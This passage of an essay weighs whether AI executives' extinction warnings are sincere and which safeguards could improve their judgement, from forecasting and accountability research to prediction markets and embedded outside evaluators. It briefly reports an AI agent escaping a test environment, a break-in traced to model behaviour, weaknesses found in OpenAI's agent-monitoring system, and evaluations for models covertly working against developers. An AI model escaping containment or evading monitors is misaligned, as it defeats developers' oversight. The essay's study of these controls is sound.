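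Other critics think the warnings are aimed at governments. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks repeated the accusation on a podcast in August 2026, while the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and making business harder for the whole industry (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

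Both men could be right if warnings hurt every AI company but help Anthropic more than they hurt it. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies whose revenue or spending on training is below a certain level. These exemptions are on the public record, and they count against the theory that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups. Anthropic could still want to burden rivals of its own size, or to restrict powerful models that anyone can download.

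A third group of critics thinks talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that when the 2023 open letter called for a pause, which no company then made, politicians were busy with discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that imagined future threats overshadow urgent present ones. Talk of extinction could have this effect even if everyone who engages in it is sincere. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether it does. Technology executives have a lot of influence over AI policy, but it probably comes from the money and power they already had.

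In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely tested the marketing theory for his newsletter, Obsolete, by collecting technology executives' statements about AI. He reasoned that if fear of extinction were good for business, the heads of the largest companies should be spreading it. Nearly all of them downplayed it instead. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped, and Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company to say outright that AI could end humanity.

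Lovely also notes that Altman and Amodei both sounded more optimistic as their companies grew, which is odd if gloom attracts money. He cites a book by Cade Metz, which says that Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 and urged him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. An employee of a leading AI company told Lovely that he had discussed the matter privately with nearly everyone relevant, and that their concern was usually genuine.

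His readers found gaps in this argument. One suggested that warnings help a small company attract talent and attention, while a large one has more to fear from regulators, so a cynical leader would issue warnings while the company was small and reassurances once it had grown. Another noted that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had agreed in early 2023 that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened. Lovely accepted that the argument that warnings are hype is strongest for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This limits his main comparison, because reassurances from Amazon or Apple show only that warnings don't benefit companies like them.

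A speech to lawmakers is a better test of the theory that AI leaders warn of extinction to win favourable laws. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, contrasts Altman's 2015 blog post about superhuman AI with his appearance before Congress in 2023, when he listed risks such as disinformation and loss of privacy but left out extinction. The site presents this as two-faced. It may be, but if Altman had been using the fear of extinction to win favourable laws, he is unlikely to have left it out.

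Warning the public about AI has also become riskier for leaders. According to Fortune (2026), there was no real public backlash against AI when the pioneering researcher Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about its dangers, and data centres were not yet a political issue. By September 2026, Axios described the AI companies as being in "full panic" about public opinion. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic after four months there, with a warning that drew 142 million views on X, and politicians from both parties were calling for guardrails. A leader who warned the public that month risked much stricter rules than one who did so in 2015, so his warning should be discounted less.

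### Explanations that fit everything

A defender of the marketing theory can answer, perhaps correctly, that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public in September 2026 and that frightening claims made its technology look powerful. But if the same theory attributes every reassurance to fear of regulators, it fits whatever a leader says and can't be used to tell which statements are sincere.

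The theory is more useful when it makes a prediction that could fail. If companies warn mainly while they are small, Anthropic should have warned less as it grew. Amodei's hopeful essay in October 2024 about what AI could do for the world fits that prediction. But he called for the whole industry to slow down in September 2026, four months after investors valued the company at $965 billion. Growth alone therefore doesn't explain how much he warns.

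People who criticize or defend technology leaders have incentives too. Reid Hoffman, whose investment firm had put money into Anthropic (Fortune, 2025), defended the company against Sacks as "one of the good guys". Sacks is also a technology investor. *The psychology of AI doom*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes people who make a mild remark about the dangers of AI, receive attention and praise for it, and become more alarmist. Having spoken out once, they also feel obliged to stay consistent. This seems true of some people, but DeepLearning.AI teaches AI courses and has reasons to prefer enthusiasm. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, and safety researchers depend on donors and employers who think the danger is real.

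Ignoring everyone with a stake in AI would leave hardly anyone who knows the subject. If Anyone Builds It recommends studying the arguments about AI rather than the executives' motives, which don't affect how a machine will behave. This is good advice for readers who can follow the arguments to the end, but most people can't and have to rely partly on who is worried. It helps that some of the worried people have little to gain from saying so. The site mentions academics and whistleblowers, as well as Lina Khan, who put the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 15% in 2023, when she was the chief American competition regulator.

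### Comparing forecasts with what happened

Outsiders can use past forecasts to measure a leader's errors without guessing at her motives. In October 2016 Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla, said one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began a small paid robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

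Both forecasts were too early, and that suited Tesla, which had been selling a "Full Self-Driving" option since 2016. But part of the error was honest, because many engineers in the 2010s underestimated how hard it would be to handle rare situations on the road. Ford, for example, promised fully autonomous cars for 2021, although it also had an interest in appearing modern.

Amodei's best-known forecast is harder to score. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within a year, but he didn't say whose code he meant. Google put its own share at well over 30% that April, and nothing suggests that the world's programmers had reached 90% by September. In October he said that the forecast had come true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* (2026)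 says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The forecast was clearly too early for the whole industry but roughly right for Anthropic. However, Anthropic did the counting itself, and people can still do most of the thinking when AI writes most of the lines.

Outside experts have tended to err in the other direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts said 8.6%, and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't),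 so lower is better. The experts scored 0.84 on this question and the superforecasters 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One question proves little, but the institute said in 2026 that its typical expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

Comparing a leader's forecasts with those of outside experts is a poor way to measure her bias. If she expects something within one year, experts expect it within five, and it takes two, she was off by only one year even though she differed from the experts by four. Her own record gives a better correction. If things she expects within a year usually take two, something she expects in three years will probably take about six. This works only if she has made a fair number of forecasts on similar subjects, and Musk's record on cars is little help in correcting anyone else's forecasts about code.

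### Judgements of safety

A warning of catastrophe usually claims both that AI will soon be extremely powerful and that people may fail to control it. The theory that such warnings are marketing is much more plausible for the first claim, because investors want powerful AI and customers want AI they can control. A leader could therefore exaggerate how fast AI is improving and still understate how dangerous it is.

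Good forecasts of capability don't show that a leader is good at judging safety. Someone who correctly predicts a new car's top speed may know nothing about its brakes. Scoring the two skills separately would help, but the largest safety judgements are almost impossible to score. Axios reports that the head of alignment science at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at over 10%. If a colleague says 1%, an outsider might start out 50% confident that the colleague is the better judge. Ten years without a catastrophe should raise that confidence only to 52%, because someone who says 10% also thinks survival is 90% likely.

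Smaller safety claims are easier to check, such as a company's claim that a safeguard may withstand attack for six months or that a test environment will contain an AI agent. OpenAI was wrong about containment in July 2026, and that mistake is better evidence of how far to trust its next safety assurance than any forecast about code. But AI leaders rarely attach a probability and a date to such claims, so nobody can yet tell whether those who predict progress well also judge danger well.

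## Which safeguards improve leaders' judgement

Telling a leader to be objective does very little. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Even when asked to be as unbiased as possible, participants still thought the study they agreed with was the better one, and came away surer of their original view. The bias disappeared when participants asked themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if its results had been the opposite.

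An executive who dismisses a failed safety test because the testers tried only 50 prompts can ask whether she would have dismissed a pass on the same 50 prompts.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff tried a similar remedy in *Creating Convergence* (1997), using the Texas motorcycle case from their earlier mock trials. Some participants had to list the weaknesses of their own case before they negotiated. The two sides' guesses about the judge's award differed by under $5,000 in these pairs and by about $22,000 in the others, and 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. Telling people about self-serving bias didn't work, because they expected to find it in their opponents but not in themselves.

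Asking people to list alternatives can backfire if the task is too demanding. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that people who had to think of ten ways a past event could have turned out differently saw the real outcome as more inevitable, apparently because they found the task so hard. A leader who tries to list ten ways her model could be dangerous, and gets stuck after four, might wrongly feel reassured.

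Reference-class forecasting, the formal version of the outside view, corrects a plan's estimates by the amount that similar past projects missed theirs. British transport officials adopted the method in 2004. By their figures, a rail project needed a budget 40% above its estimated cost for an even chance of staying within it, and 57% above for an 80% chance.

An early review applied the method to a tram line planned for Edinburgh. The promoters expected it to cost £320 million, and the review found that a budget of about £400 million would have an 80% chance of being enough. The city eventually opened a single, shortened line for £776 million. The review's figure and the final cost cover different stretches of track, but the correction seems to have been in the right direction and much too small.

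Better evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011. Researchers gave randomly chosen volunteers less than an hour of training, which included looking for comparable past cases. Over four years, these volunteers' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters. The training covered other techniques, so comparable cases may explain only part of the gain. A leader forecasting the effects of a new kind of AI model also has to choose which past cases to compare it with, and she may choose reassuring ones.

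### Answering to the right audience

A busy leader who feels sure of her judgement has little reason to do any of these exercises, but having to justify a decision to somebody else could give her one. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that it makes people more self-critical only under narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, people have to know that they will need to explain it. Their audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about any particular answer. People also shouldn't know the audience's views. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

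The conditions matter because people have easier ways to satisfy an audience than thinking hard. They can agree with the audience if they know what it wants to hear, or look for better arguments for a decision they have already made. A chief executive typically explains a launch after deciding on it, to investors whose wishes she knows, which is close to the worst arrangement for improving her judgement.

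An AI company could improve its leader's judgement by having her write down, before the safety results arrive, which results would stop the launch. She would then explain her decision to experts drawn at random from a list, so that she couldn't prepare for their particular views. This design follows from the research but wasn't tested on the heads of AI companies.

Experienced managers don't always respond to accountability as students do. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies discussed an advertisement. Making them accountable sometimes led them to emphasise what the people they answered to would accept, instead of the most accurate information.

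Lerner and Tetlock favour holding people accountable for their reasoning rather than their results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* qualifies this. In a long forecasting study, people held accountable for results became more accurate than those held accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those held accountable for reasoning were better at sharing what they knew. People held accountable for both were more accurate than the reasoning group and better at sharing knowledge than the results group. It can therefore be useful to hold a leader accountable for both when she forecasts delays or security failures. When she forecasts a catastrophe that may never happen, only her reasoning can be judged in time, because there is no result to score.

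Somebody also has to be able to demand an explanation from the leader. Tobore (2023), in *On power and its corrupting effects*, argues that people low in a hierarchy can usually challenge someone powerful only through a powerful third party, which may be biased, hard to reach or absent. Every system also has a final authority whose mistakes nobody above it can correct. These claims are argued rather than tested, but they describe a founder with a controlling vote fairly well. Such a founder may listen more if she regards her power as a responsibility, though others can't easily make her see it that way.

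### Finding out what staff know

Even leaders who reason carefully need to hear bad news. Some companies appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, 2001) compared this role with real disagreement. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate, even when the devil's advocate believed the assigned position. In a related study, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

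Appointing a devil's advocate may be better than having no critic. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan reported in 1986 that groups using one made better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus. But an executive who has lost her sincere critics can't replace them by giving somebody the role, because everyone knows he would have argued against any plan.

*Prediction markets* offer another way for information to bypass the hierarchy. Staff trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if a particular event happens, such as a product shipping on time. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, the traders collectively think the event has roughly a 30% chance of happening. An engineer who knows a project is late can profit by betting against on-time delivery, without having to confront the project's manager.

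*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous third firm, which a 2013 draft of the paper identifies as Koch Industries. Ford's market forecast weekly car sales with a mean squared error about 25% lower than that of the company's expert forecaster, so its typical error was about 14% smaller. A difference this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. Compared with forecasts implied by ranges that each company's experts had set, mean squared error was 27% lower for Google's markets and 8% to 9% lower for Koch's.

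Google's markets were too optimistic about deadlines, though. In the draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that prices overstated the chance of a project finishing on time by about 24 percentage points. They find no significant optimism in the markets on demand or product quality. Members of a project's team and their friends tended to make the optimistic trades, and they earned less as a result. Other experienced engineers, who knew the field but had less at stake, traded against them, and the bias had mostly disappeared by the time the data ended in 2007.

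Some of the team members' optimism was probably sincere, though they may also have been trying to impress their managers. Prices for good outcomes rose by 3 to 4 percentage points when Google's shares had just gone up by 2%, then fell back within days. People trying to impress a manager have no obvious reason to follow the share price. Cowgill had helped to set up Google's markets, which gave him a stake in their success, but the comparisons with experts don't depend on his opinion.

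Managers don't always welcome bad forecasts from these markets, though some act on them. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and traders kept betting that it would fail again. A senior manager joked about the "lack of brown-nosing", changed the plan and filled the post that quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four companies where senior managers closed or restricted a market after it had forecast trouble with a project, and one of those projects became a well-known disaster.

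In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Schwarz describes less dramatic obstacles. He built a prototype at Waymo, the self-driving car company, to forecast safety measures. A vice-president told him that it would help divisions share information, and that the vice-president's own division wanted the opposite. Schwarz later ran Google's second internal market, including a contest on language models that began about six months before ChatGPT came out. Its questions were mostly about Google's own progress, but executives needed to know about their rivals' progress. An Anthropic employee announced in 2024 that the company had started an internal market aimed at decision-makers.

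Staff could bet in a prediction market on whether an AI agent will escape a test environment this quarter. The odds would give a leader some evidence of how far to trust the company's controls, provided that she kept the market open even when they were embarrassing. Prediction markets can't price the largest risk, human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

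An adviser with a conflict of interest is often expected only to declare it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether disclosure protects the people being advised. Participants saw jars of coins briefly and from a distance, and estimated their value with suggestions from advisers who had examined the jars closely. Advisers who earned more when participants were accurate suggested $16 on average. Those who earned more when participants guessed high suggested $20 if the conflict stayed secret and $24 if they had to disclose it.

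Participants discounted advice when the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but not by enough. Their estimates became less accurate and they earned less, while the advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and felt freer to do so once they had given a warning.

Disclosure can work better when advisers can avoid conflicts of interest. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict often avoided having one, so that they would have nothing to disclose. When an AI company discloses that it pays its evaluator, that doesn't make the evaluator's report reliable. The disclosure does more good if embarrassment leads the company to find an evaluator it doesn't pay.

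### Boards, promises and employees

A board can dismiss a chief executive, so it has more direct power over her than any adviser does. OpenAI said in 2024 that a safety committee of its board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could delay a launch until it was satisfied about safety. However, the company pays its directors, and they rely on its managers for most of what they know about it. The attempt to remove Altman also showed that a board's legal power may not be enough if staff and investors oppose its decision.

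Advance commitments protect against a leader's standards slipping as they become harder to keep. A company decides what would make it stop before it has much to lose by stopping. But the company can usually rewrite its own commitments. Besides dropping its pause pledge, Anthropic changed a 2023 promise about the safety levels it assigns to its models, which was to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections without having defined level 4 as fully as it had promised. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version did define the capabilities that would require level 4. The older promise had also covered tests for early warning signs, which the new version left out.

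A company that learns something should be able to improve its rules, so rewriting a policy isn't always a bad sign. An outside body could keep the original text and publish its own view of each change before it took effect. The company could still make changes, but it would have to explain them first.

Employees may be the first to notice a broken promise, and they often suffer for saying so. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who had exposed fraud and whose names were known, 82% said they had been fired, had left under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to come forward. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of what the government recovers,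 and 14% in other industries.

California's SB 53 bans retaliation but doesn't offer rewards like these. It also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report on new models when they release them. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The largest developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any, and the law gives nobody the power to approve or block a release.

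Talking to evaluators can be risky for staff too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Such fear makes staff less useful to evaluators, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

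### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026 Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage is too late, because the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and wanted to do this work, so it stood to benefit from the argument, but the break-in did happen before any release.

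Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can object to a removal in public without revealing what was removed.

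Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and pays for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Accenture might therefore lose far more than its evaluation contract if it offended Anthropic. The article also cites an open letter in which evaluators say that people in this role shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

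OpenAI had tried a smaller version in the summer. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks and found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently say what OpenAI had removed, and they hadn't checked its claim to have fixed the weaknesses affecting its safeguards. They still found faults that OpenAI's staff had missed, which is the best evidence so far that embedding works.

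On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and its monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

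These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Apollo's six researchers may talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

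*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of its publication rights, which are mixed. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI has retreated from Altman's promise. I think this is fair for now, although a four-month pilot could lead to something closer to what Altman promised.

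Conversations with staff matter more here than in an ordinary inspection. The GPT-4o testers had only a feeling that something was off, which is unlikely to appear in a training record. An evaluator who can speak only to approved staff could read every file and still not hear about it.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but it is voluntary and lets them choose which one. Illinois has passed an audit law, which is harder for companies to abandon than a pledge. But auditors valued a company more highly when they worked for its seller, even in their private estimates, so a compulsory audit can still be biased.

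Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a way to make auditors more honest in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

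AI companies currently choose their own evaluators, as the table shows.

| Safeguard | Who appoints | Who pays | Who may publish | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI's board | OpenAI | OpenAI | The committee can delay it |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Non-profits use their own funds, under a plan Anthropic described | METR, with narrow removals that it can contest | Anthropic |
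| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture, with more limited rights than METR | Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | The industry had no settled rules in October | Apollo, with limits on evidence and staff conversations | OpenAI |
| Employees protected by SB 53 | Nobody | Employees bear most of the personal risk | Employees can report serious dangers to the authorities | The company |

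The Gujarat system would be hard to copy because far fewer firms can assess a frontier model than can measure smoke. With so few evaluators available, they are also likely to work for several developers and depend on all of them for access. Companies also reasonably fear leaks. Anthropic withholds the design of its models partly because evaluators may also work for rivals, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

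Rivals can check each other, and they have less reason to be lenient. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. But neither would want to show a competitor its unreleased models, and both might overlook a danger that people across their industry prefer not to see.

### What the safeguards leave untouched

Several safeguards protect much less than they appear to if they rely on the same information. Suppose a company's testers, its board and an outside evaluator would each miss 40% of serious faults. If they looked independently, all three would miss a given fault only about 6% of the time (0.4³). If the board and the evaluator just read the testers' report, they would miss whatever the testers missed, so all three would miss a given fault 40% of the time. This is a strong reason to let evaluators choose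 their own questions and run their own tests.

Whistleblower laws help people who see a danger and are afraid to say so, but they do nothing about a false belief that the whole staff shares, because nobody then has anything to report. Outside evaluators can challenge that belief, but neither they nor a new chief executive would remove a selection effect that favours optimists. Exercises that improve reasoning have little effect on a leader who already estimates the danger correctly but gives too little weight to the people it threatens.

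None of these safeguards removes competitive pressure. In the race model, even teams that judge the danger perfectly cut their precautions to improve their chances of winning. Published evaluations could make an agreement between rivals easier by letting each check what the other is doing, but someone would still have to negotiate and enforce it.
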